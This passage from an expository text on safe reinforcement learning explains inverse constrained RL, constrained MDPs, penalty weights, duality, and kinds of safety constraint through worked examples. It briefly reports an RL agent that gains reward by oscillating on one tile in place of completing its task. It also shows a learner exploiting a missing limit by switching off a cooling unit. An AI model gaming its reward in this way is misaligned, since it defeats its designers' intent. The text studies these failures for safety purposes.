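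Recognising a violation is often easier than listing every possible one. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) gives the example of a formula that penalises every kind of unsafe driving. The formula would have to cover aggressive lane changes and risky overtakes and account for every nearby vehicle and pedestrian, and its designers would have to settle questions on which reasonable people disagree.

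Other limits change with the circumstances. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the gap a driver leaves when merging onto a highway. The gap can be short in slow, dense traffic and good weather, but it has to be longer at high speed in bad weather. A single fixed minimum would be too strict in the first case or too lax in the second.

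### What a learner does with a missing limit

Switching off the corner unit saves electricity and might leave every sensor below 27°C. A learner that minimises energy use will therefore switch it off, and its violation count will stay at zero while the batteries wear out. Searching for higher reward makes such failures more likely, because an unwritten limit matters mainly where breaking it would increase the reward.

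Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with two bridges. The lower one is the quicker route to a goal, but in the real world a lion sits on it. The simulator contains no lion, so a learner trained there takes the lower bridge, while a person who knows about the lion takes the upper one. In a small game they built, an agent is supposed to drive clockwise round a track and earns 3 points each time it drives onto a marked tile. A learner trained only to earn points moved back and forth on one tile and scored more than an agent that went round as intended.

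A pessimistic offline learner would probably leave the corner unit on, because the logs contain no examples of it switched off. But it would also leave on a unit at the other end of the hall that protects nothing in particular. If engineers let it explore to get the saving from switching off that second unit, it needs some way to tell the two units apart.

### Inferring a limit from what nobody does

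Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the reward people are pursuing from their behaviour. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning takes the reward as known and estimates the limits they are respecting. If people who are good at a task keep passing up an action that would earn more reward, an unwritten limit may be the reason. The method therefore uses the absence of unsafe actions as evidence, although the same absence leaves an ordinary learner with no examples to learn from.

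Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a procedure.

1. Describe the task without the unwritten limits. A general model of driving might allow speeds up to 500 km/h, although the road in question has a limit of 100.
2. Calculate how people would behave if nothing else restrained them. The model assumes that they favour rewarding behaviour without being perfect, so that the chance of a whole sequence of states and actions $\xi$ is

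$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z}$$

Here $R(\xi)$ is the sequence's total reward, and $\beta$ sets how strongly people pursue reward. $Z$ is the sum of $e^{\beta R}$ over all possible sequences, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.
3. Discard any candidate limit, such as a ban on one place or one action, that would rule out a recorded sequence. For each remaining candidate, add up the probability of the sequences it would rule out.
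4. Adopt the candidate that rules out the most probability, recalculate the probabilities, and repeat. Stop when the next limit would hardly improve the match between the model and the records.

Step 4 picks the most likely explanation because of how a limit $C$ changes the probability of $N$ independent records:

$$P(\text{records} \mid C) = \frac{\prod_{i=1}^{N} e^{\beta R(\xi_i)}}{Z(C)^N}$$

The numerator of the likelihood is the same for every limit that permits all the records. The denominator shrinks as the limit removes sequences, and it shrinks most when those sequences have high reward. A program that maximizes the likelihood and can ban any set of sequences would therefore ban every sequence missing from the records. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one simple limit at a time and stopping early.

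### A worked example

Suppose a delivery robot is to take over trips from a dock to a lift, and that the records show 20 trips by human drivers. There are three routes. The loading bay takes 4 minutes, the main corridor 6, and a detour through a storeroom 14. All 20 drivers took the corridor. Let the reward be minus the number of minutes, and let $\beta = 1$. The model gives these chances for a single trip:

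| Route | Minutes | No limit | Bay forbidden | Storeroom forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading bay | 4 | 88.1% | 0 | 88.1% |
| Corridor | 6 | 11.9% | 99.97% | 11.9% |
| Storeroom | 14 | 0.004% | 0.03% | 0 |

With no safety limit, the chance that all 20 independent trips would use the corridor is less than one in a billion billion. If the loading bay is off limits, the chance is 99.3 per cent. The procedure therefore infers a limit on the bay, although it has no record of harm there.

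Forbidding the storeroom explains almost nothing about the 20 trips, because drivers would have avoided it anyway. We can't tell from the trips whether it is full of glassware or empty. This doesn't matter while the robot only goes to the lift. But if the shortest route for a later delivery goes through the storeroom, the robot will have no inferred limit to stop it.

One exception can also hide a real limit. If one driver had crossed the bay in an emergency, step 3 would have rejected the ban, no matter how consistently the other 19 avoided the bay.

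### Tests on people and robots

Scobee and Sastry first tried the procedure on a simulated grid of 9 by 9 squares. From 100 recorded journeys, it correctly identified limits on places, on an action and on a feature of certain squares. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal lay to the right and that move would have been rare even without the ban. With fewer than 10 journeys and a lenient stopping rule, many of the limits it proposed were false.

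They then recorded 16 volunteers walking round an obstacle on the floor, and estimated the reward from earlier walks across the empty space. The procedure detected the obstacle. It marked only some of the squares the obstacle covered, but ruling those out made the others unlikely to be crossed. It also proposed three limits that did not exist.

A table of grid squares does not work for a machine with dozens of continuous readings, so Anwar and colleagues train a neural network that scores each state-action pair between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted). Their method trains a policy under the current scores and compares its behaviour with the demonstrators'. It then lowers the scores of pairs that only the policy visits, raises the scores of pairs the demonstrators visit, and trains the policy again. A further term in the objective pushes scores towards 1, so that the network forbids as little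 as it can.

The researchers tested this on two simulated robots that earn reward for distance and run backwards more easily than forwards. The hidden limit forbade going more than 3 units backwards. The learners came to match the demonstrators in both reward and safety, as did a rival method adapted from imitation learning. The researchers then applied the limits learned on a four-legged robot to two different robots, one of them the same robot with two legs disabled. The rival method's limits kept the new robots safe but stopped them from doing their tasks, and they earned less reward than robots that ignored the limit.

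### Many limits fit the same records

The storeroom is an example of a general problem. Kim and colleagues point out that if two limits differ only in situations the demonstrators never enter, we cannot tell from the records which is right. They work out that identifying a limit exactly generally takes as many suitably different demonstrators as there are pairs of state and action, and that each must pursue a different reward and be held back by the limit. For a grid of 81 squares and 8 moves, that is 648 demonstrators.

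They settle for a policy that is as safe as the demonstrators and earns at least as much reward, and they use records from several tasks to get closer to the true limits. In their main test, a simulated four-legged robot had to reach ten different goals in a maze whose walls it could pass through with a penalty. With records from only one goal, the method inferred walls that did not exist and would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten separate sets of limits and then combining them also failed. Training one network on the records from all ten goals roughly recovered the real maze.

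Where the logs don't show whether an action is safe, designers have to choose which mistake to risk. Preferring the fewest limits, as Anwar and colleagues do, can leave unsafe actions permitted. Forbidding every action absent from the logs avoids this, but it also rules out any improvement on past practice that needs a new action. A plant operator might reasonably want the first rule for settings that can only waste energy and the second for settings that can break equipment, but somebody has to decide which settings are which.

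### Wrong rewards and old habits

The inference also depends on knowing what the demonstrators wanted. Suppose the drivers avoided the loading bay because they disliked the noise. If the reward counts only minutes, the procedure will wrongly infer that the bay was banned. Learning the reward and the limits together does not remove the ambiguity, because, as *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) notes, many combinations of the two can produce the same behaviour.

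*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a minimal example with two actions, worth 0 and 2, and a limit that allows the second at most three-quarters of the time. Under the kind of behaviour model described above, people would choose the second action 88 per cent of the time without the limit, so with it they choose that action three-quarters of the time. Raising the second action's reward from 2 to 20 would not change their observed behaviour. Under the same model, a reward of about 1.1 with no limit would also produce this behaviour.

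Habits are a more serious problem for a plant, because a program that infers safety limits from logs can treat a habit as a limit. Given the logs of BCOOLER's predecessor and an energy reward, such a program would probably have inferred a ban on colder condenser water, but using colder water later produced part of BCOOLER's savings.

The inference is most reliable when the old controller was close to optimal, but then a learner has little to gain by replacing it. If a learner has a lot to gain, the old controller must have passed up many savings for no safety reason, and each missed saving looks like a safety limit.

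The size of the missed saving offers some guidance, since operators may overlook a saving of 1 per cent, but several shifts are unlikely to overlook one of 20 per cent for years. The number of independent decisions also matters. The loading bay calculation treats 20 trips as 20 separate choices. If one driver chose the corridor on the first day and the others followed, there was only one choice, and under the model, that choice has a 12 per cent chance with no limit in force.

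Random errors in demonstrations do less harm than consistent habits because they don't all push in the same direction. When Kim and colleagues added noise to their demonstrators' actions, the program no longer recovered the exact limit, but the resulting policy earned more reward than the demonstrators and was just as safe.

### Limits that belong to one machine

Even perfect demonstrators may not reveal the limit they have in mind. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, consider a driver who must not hit a tree. The driver also has to avoid every state from which hitting the tree is inevitable, such as being 10 metres away at high speed. Forbidding only the collision leads to the same behaviour as forbidding all of those states, so safe driving cannot show which rule the driver was following. Qadri and colleagues prove that,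 under idealised conditions, inferring the constraint from demonstrations recovers the larger set of forbidden states.

The set of safe states depends on the machine. A lorry that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, while a car that brakes at 8 needs 25. Limits inferred from how lorry drivers behave would keep the car twice as far from a wall as it needs to be.

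Qadri and colleagues tested this with a simulated vehicle steering around a circular obstacle, using about 200 demonstrations each for an agile and a sluggish version. The inferred forbidden region was larger for the sluggish vehicle. They add that most earlier experiments used agile machines, for which the two sets nearly coincide, which may be why the limits Anwar and colleagues inferred transferred so well. One remedy they propose is to collect demonstrations on several different machines and forbid only what all the inferred limits forbid.

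A cooling plant changes in the same way when its owner replaces equipment. An inferred minimum fan speed may reflect how slowly the old cooling units responded, and would then restrict the new ones unnecessarily.

### Learning from safe records alone

Most of these methods let a learner break the inferred limits in a simulator, or need extra data from policies that may have broken them. Anwar and colleagues hoped for a version that needs only logs, and named plant controllers as a case where even a basic simulator is hard to build. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) comes close to such a version.

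The method first trains a model on the safe records to predict how each action changes the state. It then takes short stretches of the records, alters the actions slightly and uses the model to predict the results. It keeps the altered versions that would have earned more reward than the original, counting the estimated reward still to come. Finally, it trains a network to classify these versions as forbidden and the recorded behaviour as permitted.

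If the demonstrator's behaviour was the best possible within the limits, any alternative that would have earned more must break a limit. Otherwise, the demonstrator's behaviour would not have been the best possible. In practice the model and the reward estimates contain errors, so the researchers treat a higher predicted reward as a strong hint of a limit and not as proof.

In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the inferred forbidden area and the true one averaged 0.707, where 1 is a perfect match. The strongest earlier offline method scored 0.425, although it had also received data that could include violations. Planned routes spent 4 to 9 per cent of their time in forbidden areas, compared with 14 to 21 per cent for the earlier method. On five simulated robot tasks, violations fell by 35 to 97 per cent. This is a large improvement on a poor record, but one robot still broke its limit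 on about 15 steps in every 1,000, far more than an industrial plant would accept.

The same study shows why the direction of an error matters. In a simpler test, the program was told that the limit was a position the robot must not back past, and had to estimate only the number from a single recorded run. For two robots with a true limit of −3, the estimates were −2.98 and −2.05. The second estimate needlessly closes off nearly a third of the permitted distance behind the starting point. The earlier method put the second robot's limit at −3.99, which would let it go almost a full unit into the forbidden area. Zhang and colleagues link their error for that robot to demonstrations that fitted the assumption of optimal behaviour less well.

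*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) trains a critic to assign higher values to recorded behaviour than to unrecorded actions on average, allowing for uncertainty about which states are safe. This is meant to discourage unfamiliar behaviour while still letting the learner find actions that lead back to safety.

Another approach is to collect new demonstrations that help identify the limit. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes a method that chooses their starting points and goals to reduce uncertainty about it. In the delivery example, someone would ask the drivers for a few trips to a room on the far side of the storeroom. If they all went the long way round, that would be evidence that crossing the storeroom is not allowed, whereas walking straight through would show that it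 is.

### Asking people about examples

Since people recognise a violation more easily than they describe one, researchers can show them behaviour and ask. Chirra and colleagues show an evaluator a whole run, divide it into segments, and ask of each segment whether anything unsafe happened in it. Every moment in a segment gets the segment's label, and a network learns to predict the labels. With enough answers, its estimate of the chance that a given state and action are safe approaches

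$$\hat p = \frac{n_{\text{safe}}}{n_{\text{safe}} + n_{\text{unsafe}}}$$

where the two counts record how often that pair has turned up in segments with each label. The program treats anything below one half as unsafe.

If the evaluator answers correctly, an unsafe moment appears only in unsafe segments, so its estimate is 0 and the program flags it. A harmless moment can get the wrong label. Suppose a car is in an ordinary position that appears in 60 unsafe segments and 40 safe ones, because drivers often pass through it just before cutting in. Its estimate is 0.4, so the program forbids it. Shorter segments reduce these mistakes but require more answers from the evaluator. All the errors are on the side of caution, provided that the evaluator has seen every situation the policy will meet.

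To save effort, the program sends the evaluator only runs that contain enough situations the evaluator has not yet seen, and it does so less often as training goes on. Chirra and colleagues report results close to those of a learner that knows the true cost. Because the evaluator has to see unsafe behaviour to label it, the method suits a simulator better than a running plant.

Evaluators may also prefer to give a single verdict on a whole run. *TraCeS* (2025) works from such verdicts and estimates which step made a run unsafe. Comparisons between runs are less direct evidence about safety, since a person who prefers one run to another may care about speed, comfort and safety at once. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) tries to learn from these mixed preferences without asking people to separate their reasons, whereas inverse constrained methods assume the reasons are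 already separate.

### Manuals, language models and corrections

Text and images contain some knowledge about danger before anyone operates the machine. *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (2025) starts from the risk estimates of a model that interprets images and text, then refines them with videos that show what people avoid, including through small detours. This could help with the storeroom, where behaviour provides no evidence, because a model that recognises glassware can guess that a robot should not drive into it.

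*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) infers limits as ordinary sentences and tests the idea on a small text-based navigation task. An engineer can read and challenge such a limit more easily than a neural network's scores. A language model could also draft limits from a plant's manuals, permits and alarm settings for engineers to check. These documents are a good source for maximum pressures and temperatures, but a cooling unit's manual will not mention batteries placed beside it later.

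Limits from any of these sources will need revising once the system is running, as BCOOLER's did. Many methods that learn limits from demonstrations have to retrain the policy repeatedly, which is too slow for a robot that should respond immediately. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) describes a method that lets a robot update its limit while it works, using corrections in which a person only has to indicate a direction.

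Corrections depend on somebody noticing the problem. A person standing next to a robot arm will see it reach too far. The server hall has no sensor in the battery corner, so its operators would probably learn that the air there was too warm only when the batteries failed early.

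## Stating safety as a constraint instead of a penalty

A designer with a written safety limit still has to decide how the learner will take it into account. A penalty in the reward needs a size, and BCOOLER's developers found it very hard to get anyone to name one. With a constraint, the designer instead states the most cost a policy may incur, and the learner looks for the highest reward among the policies that stay within that limit.

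### The constrained model

The usual way to write this down is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit the framework to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. The publisher, Routledge, describes the book's subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as keeping delays short and throughput high. The model adds one or more cost functions $c_1, \dots, c_m$ to the usual states, actions and rewards, and a limit $d_i$ for each cost:

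$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d_i, \quad i=1,\dots,m$$

The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total of each cost is at or below its limit. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ means an average over everything that might happen while policy $\pi$ is in control. In the server hall, $c_1$ could be 1 on every step with the air above 27°C and 0 otherwise, and $c_2$ could count how often a chiller switches on. If no policy meets all the limits, the problem has no solution and somebody has to relax a limit, as BCOOLER's team did when its limits conflicted.

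A limit on a discounted total is hard to interpret. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the hall is too warm on 1 per cent of steps, spread evenly, the total for $c_1$ is $0.01 \times 100 = 1$. A limit of 1 therefore allows about 14 minutes of overheating a day. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that the model also works with the total cost until a task ends or with the average cost per step. An operator would probably find either easier to check.

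### A choice between fast and slow

For example, a machine might have two actions. The fast one has a reward of 10 and a cost of 2, the slow one has a reward of 4 and no cost, and the average cost may not exceed 1. A policy that picks the fast action with probability $p$ has an average reward of $4 + 6p$ and an average cost of $2p$. The limit allows $p$ up to one half, so the best policy picks each action half the time and has an average reward of 7.

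If a penalty replaces the limit, the learner maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, where $\lambda$ is a fixed weight. The fast action is then worth $10 - 2\lambda$ and the slow one 4.

| Weight $\lambda$ | Fast action's score | Slow action's score | Learner's choice | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | always fast | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | indifferent | 4 to 10 | 0 to 2 |
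| 4 | 2 | 4 | always slow | 4 | 0 |

With any penalty weight below 3, the learner breaks the limit, and with any weight above 3, it gives up 3 points of reward that the limit would have allowed. At exactly 3, every mixture scores the same, so the learner has no reason to prefer the equal one.

The number 3 still measures how much the policy gains when the limit is loosened. Raising the limit from 1 to 1.1 lets the policy choose the fast action 55 per cent of the time and earn 7.3, a gain of 3 points per unit of extra cost. Kushwaha and colleagues call the multiplier, the weight that fits a given limit, the price of a constraint. A designer who knew the multiplier in advance could set the right weight, but calculating it requires solving the constrained problem first.

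The best policy in this case must choose at random, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning some policy with a fixed action in each state is always among the best. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (*Operations Research*) proves that with $K$ limits on long-run average cost, an optimal policy needs to randomise in at most $K$ states, provided that there are finitely many states and actions and every fixed policy eventually stays within one connected set of states.

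Engineers may still dislike a plant whose settings depend on chance. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) raises the same objection for websites and self-driving cars, where random decisions are hard to explain and to account for. A machine that can remember its last action could instead alternate between fast and slow, with the same average. If each state must have a fixed action, even finding out whether any policy meets the limits is NP-hard, so no known method is quick on every large problem. If random choices are allowed, linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, solves the whole problem, provided there are few states and engineers know how the system responds to each action.

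### Choosing a weight in practice

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tested a mixed reward on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and walking with a two-legged, a four-legged and a humanoid body. Each had its own limits. For the cart, they covered its position, its acceleration, and the speed of the pole when nearly upright. The reward at each step was

$$r_m = (1-\alpha)\,r_b + \alpha\,r_c$$

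where $r_b$ is the ordinary reward for the task, $r_c$ is the number of limits satisfied at that step, and $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1. They trained two leading algorithms at a range of weights. As $\alpha$ rose, the learners soon took the limits into account, but too high a value quickly hurt their performance on the task. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues call this approach naive and use it to illustrate the conflict between the goals. They recommend reporting each part of the reward separately, since the sum does not show which goal the learner gave up. Their $r_c$ has a further weakness. It gives the same credit whichever limit the learner breaks, so the designer cannot mark one as more important than another.

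A designer who combines reward and a safety penalty has to search for the weight that gives the desired level of safety. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives an example from ordinary deep learning, where a neural network had to perform its task with at least half of its parameters set to zero. Finding a suitable weight took seven complete training runs, two to bracket the answer and five to narrow it down. On a plant, each run would require weeks of operation under a policy that might be unsafe. *Position* adds that a weight found for one problem often fails on another, because its effect depends on the units and sizes of the quantities it balances.

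Their other objection is that penalties weaken accountability. An engineer who raises the permitted temperature from 27 to 28°C has visibly changed a requirement, and a colleague can object. Reducing a penalty weight may have the same effect on the hall, but it looks like routine tuning. Anyone can also check a written limit against the plant's readings. Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for negotiable preferences, such as smooth changes of fan speed. They also concede that constrained problems can be hard to solve, and that a model that meets a limit on its training data may break it on new data.

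### What duality guarantees

In the fast and slow case, a weight of 3 gave the learner no reason to choose the right policy, but it does reveal how much the right policy earns. To see this, give the learner credit for any allowance it leaves unused:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

Here $J_r$ and $J_c$ are the policy's expected reward and cost. For a policy within the limit, the last bracket is zero or negative, so its score is at least its reward. The highest score at any weight is therefore at least the best reward the limit allows. The fast action scores $10 - \lambda$ and the slow one $4 + \lambda$, so the highest score is 8 at a weight of 2, 7 at a weight of 3, and 8 at a weight of 4. This highest score is smallest at a weight of 3, where it equals the best mixture's reward of 7, so the duality gap (the difference between the two) is zero.

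Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that this holds for constrained reinforcement learning in general if the rewards and costs at each step are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly below every limit. Always choosing the slow action satisfies the second condition here, since its cost of 0 is below the limit of 1.

The proof uses how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. For any blend of two policies' frequencies, there is a third policy that produces it. Expected reward and cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, so the third policy's reward and cost are the same blend of the other two policies' rewards and costs. This means that on a graph of the best reward against the cost limit, the curve never falls below the straight line joining any two of its points.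 So for each limit, some penalty weight makes the matching point on the curve one of the best when the weighted cost is subtracted from the reward.

Without random choices, a penalty may be unable to reproduce the constrained answer. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of choosing an angle $x$ between 0 and 90° to minimise $\cos x$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit. With a limit of 0.5, the answer is 30°, where the cosine is 0.87. If the limit is replaced by a penalty on the sine, every weight below 1 leads to 90°, where the sine is twice the limit, and every weight above 1 leads to 0°, where the cosine is 1. Choosing 0° half the time and 90° the other half would give an average sine of 0.5 and an average cosine of 0.5, lower than the cosine at 30°, but it would break the limit on half of the attempts.

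The theorem concerns the value of the best policy, but a learner still has to find that policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), by the same four researchers, addresses this problem. Its example is an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base. From the base it has to go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. Choosing between the two moves with a fair coin at every step is optimal and gives each place a third of the time.

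Fixed rewards for each place do not reliably produce this behaviour. If both regions are worth more than the base, the agent does best by staying in one of them permanently. If they are worth less, it shuttles between the base and a region, so the two regions together get half its time instead of two-thirds. If all three places are worth the same, every behaviour scores equally. The researchers therefore keep adjusting the weights while the agent works, so that a neglected region gains value until the agent goes there.

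Paternain and colleagues extend the result to neural networks that can imitate any policy closely, but small errors add up over time. An error of $\varepsilon$ in the policy can shift the frequencies by up to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\varepsilon$ when $\gamma = 0.99$. The theorem also assumes one fixed system. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the designer knows only a range for how the system responds and wants the policy to hold up in the worst case. The gap in that example closes only when the range shrinks to a single value. An ageing cooling plant is closer to this example than to a fixed system.

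### What an average permits

Suppose each five-minute reading above the server hall's temperature limit has a cost of 1. One controller lets the air get slightly too warm for a single reading every day. Another keeps the hall cool for 99 days and lets it overheat for 100 readings, more than eight hours, on the hundredth. Both have an average cost of 1 a day, so a limit of 1 on the average daily cost allows both and does not distinguish between them.

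Averaging also lets low costs in safe situations offset high costs in dangerous ones. Suppose half of all runs of the two-action machine start on cool days. The policy can choose the fast action every time, at a cost of 0 on cool days and 2 on hot ones, and still average 1. The cool days do nothing to protect someone working in the hall on a hot day. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* uses a similar example to show that the best action in a state can depend on how often the system starts there, which is never true in an unconstrained problem.

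### Stricter kinds of limit

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Wachi, Shen and Sui, compares seven ways to write a safety constraint, and other authors add limits on the worst outcomes. These are the main alternatives to constraining an average.

- A state-wise constraint requires $c(s_t,a_t) \le w$ at every step, where $w$ is the limit for a single step. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot holding a glass, which may let go only when the glass is on a stable surface.
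- A chance constraint caps the probability of a bad run. It may count any run that enters an unsafe state, or, as in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024), only runs whose total cost exceeds a threshold.
- A cap on every run requires the total cost to stay within the limit each time, with no averaging across runs.
- A tail constraint limits the average cost of the worst few runs, such as the worst 5 per cent. Statisticians call this average the conditional value at risk.

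Applied to the two controllers, with one day as a run, they give different verdicts:

| Limit | One warm reading every day | 100 warm readings on one day in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 1 | allowed | allowed |
| Chance of any violation at most 5% a day | forbidden (100%) | allowed (1%) |
| Total cost at most 10 on every day | allowed | forbidden |
| Average cost of the worst 5% of days at most 5 | allowed (1) | forbidden (20) |
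| No violation at any step | forbidden | forbidden |

The chance constraint rules out the mild controller but allows the one that overheats the hall for eight hours, because it limits how often something goes wrong, regardless of how badly. The tail constraint allows the mild controller and rules out the other.

Some of these limits can replace others. Wachi and colleagues point out that the chance of entering an unsafe state at least once is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps. A learner can therefore keep the chance at or below 5 per cent by using the ordinary constrained model to keep the expected number at or below 0.05. This substitute limit is stricter than necessary. The controller that overheats on one day in 100 averages one unsafe step a day, 20 times the substitute limit, although its chance of a violation is only 1 per cent.

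A state-wise constraint can also be written in the ordinary model by setting the limit to zero. If costs are never negative and their expected total is zero, the cost must be zero on every step that can occur. But no policy can have an expected total below zero, so none can be strictly under the limit, and the duality theorem's second condition fails. The theorem then no longer guarantees a zero gap, though the gap may still be zero, as it is for the fast and slow actions, where any weight above 3 makes the learner always choose the slow action.

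### Which limit suits which danger

Overheating does more damage the hotter a server gets and the longer it stays hot. A server that spends five minutes at 27.1°C will probably be fine. A cap on each run's total cost suits this kind of harm if the cost grows with every degree above the limit. A cost that only counts readings above the limit would treat 27.1°C and 40°C alike. The operator could add a state-wise limit at a higher temperature where equipment fails immediately.

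A collision needs a different treatment, since 99 clean trips do not make up for a crash on the hundredth. Zhao and colleagues call collision avoidance a state-wise constraint because it depends only on the current situation. Kushwaha and colleagues write it as a minimum distance to other vehicles at every step. They give similar limits for drone altitude and for robot joint torque, where exceeding the maximum once can ruin the hardware. A distance limit also counts a near miss as a violation, so the learner gets a warning before anyone is hurt.

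On a real road, however, no policy can guarantee the minimum distance, because another driver may swerve. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) calls it impractical to strictly satisfy a constraint at every step when outcomes are random, so researchers often require the constraint to hold with high probability instead. The designer then has to check whether that probability applies to each step or to a whole trip. A car that decides ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If each one independently has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the limit, the chance of at least one violation in an hour is about 3.5 per cent.

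### Budgets that change after training

The constrained model needs its limit before training starts, but an operator may not know the right limit until they can see the trade-off. A budgeted Markov decision process makes the limit an input to the policy, so the learner trains once for a range of limits and the operator chooses one afterwards. *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2019) credits this model to a 2016 paper by Boutilier and Lu. For the fast and slow actions, the policy for a budget $\beta$ between 0 and 2 picks the fast action with probability $\beta/2$ and earns $4 + 3\beta$, so an operator can see that raising the budget from 1 to 1.5 adds 1.5 points. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues think this suits the common case in which operators would accept small violations for a large improvement.

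In Carrara and colleagues' method, each decision also sets the budget for the next step, so the policy can save its budget for when taking risks brings more reward. They start training runs with budgets drawn evenly from the whole range, so the policy learns both cautious and bold behaviour. They prove that their update rule is not guaranteed to converge, although it did in their two simulated tests, a spoken dialogue system and a car choosing manoeuvres in traffic. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a similar method that adapts to limits not used in training.

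Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, use a budget to rule out actions one step at a time, learning only from logs. Their method estimates the least future cost $Q_C^*(s,a)$ that any policy could achieve after a given action, and permits the action only if

$$Q_C^*(s,a) \le \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the budget that remains. In the simplest version, each cost reduces the budget:

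$$\delta' = \frac{\delta - c(s,a)}{\gamma}$$

Dividing by $\gamma$ corrects for discounting. Suppose the budget is 5 and there is almost no discounting. An action that costs 3 now and at least 1 later is permitted, but it leaves only 2, so the same action is forbidden the next time. If the same action always has the same result, this keeps every run within its budget, which would rule out the controller that overheated for eight hours. When results are random, an unlucky step can use up more of the budget than estimated and leave no permitted action, so Brahmanage and Kumar track a different quantity in that case.

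They report that the method matched or beat the best earlier methods on standard benchmarks and in a ship-navigation task built from recorded vessel tracks. The Singapore Strait, for example, has plenty of records, but its lanes are too narrow and its traffic too heavy to let a learner experiment there. This method also fails when the logs contain no violations, because the estimated future cost is then zero for every action and no action exceeds the budget.

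### Every policy on the way

All of these limits apply to a single policy, but learning produces a sequence of them, $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots, \pi_n$, each of which may control the plant for a time. In Zhao and colleagues' terms, safety after convergence requires only the last one, $\pi_n$, to meet the limits, while safety during learning requires it of them all:

$$J_c(\pi_k) \le d \quad\text{for every } k = 1,\dots,n$$

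With a state-wise constraint, each policy in the sequence must keep within the limit at every step.

Two learners can reach the same mixture of fast and slow actions by different routes. One starts with the slow action and then picks the fast one 20, 40 and finally 50 per cent of the time, at average costs of 0, 0.4, 0.8 and 1. The other starts with the fast action and then picks it 80, 60 and finally 50 per cent of the time, at average costs of 2, 1.6, 1.2 and 1. Only the second learner breaks the limit, and it does so with every policy except its last.

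Of 18 online methods for limiting expected total cost, Wachi and colleagues credit one with a proven safety guarantee during training and five with a guarantee only after convergence. The other 12, which include some of the most widely used, have neither. When the limit must hold at every step with certainty, they credit nine of ten methods with both guarantees. Surveys sometimes differ on the same method. Wachi and colleagues classify one that combines reinforcement learning with a control-theory safety filter as safe during training, but Zhao and colleagues classify it as safe only after convergence.

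In Zhao and colleagues' survey, the guarantees for state-wise limits depend on assumptions such as an exact model of the system's dynamics, a digital twin, or a safe default policy. Methods that need less prior knowledge start from a safe policy and expand step by step, so they explore more cautiously.

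## Training a policy under a cost limit

On the machine with a fast and a slow action, a weight of 3 on cost matched the limit, but finding that weight required solving the problem first. Constrained training methods search for the right weight, or an equivalent, while the policy is learning. Until they find it, the policy may exceed the limit.

### The multiplier method

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated test tasks, explains the idea with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Once the designer has chosen an acceptable collision rate, the program raises the fine until the car meets it. The multiplier plays the part of the fine. Researchers also call this the Lagrangian or primal-dual method. Each round of training has four steps:

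1. The current policy runs for a batch of steps while the program records rewards and costs.
2. The program estimates the policy's average total cost per run, $J_C$, and compares it with the limit $d$.
3. It adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + K\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ rises when the cost is over the limit and falls when it is under, at a rate set by $K$. The algorithm then updates the policy to increase reward minus $\lambda$ times cost.

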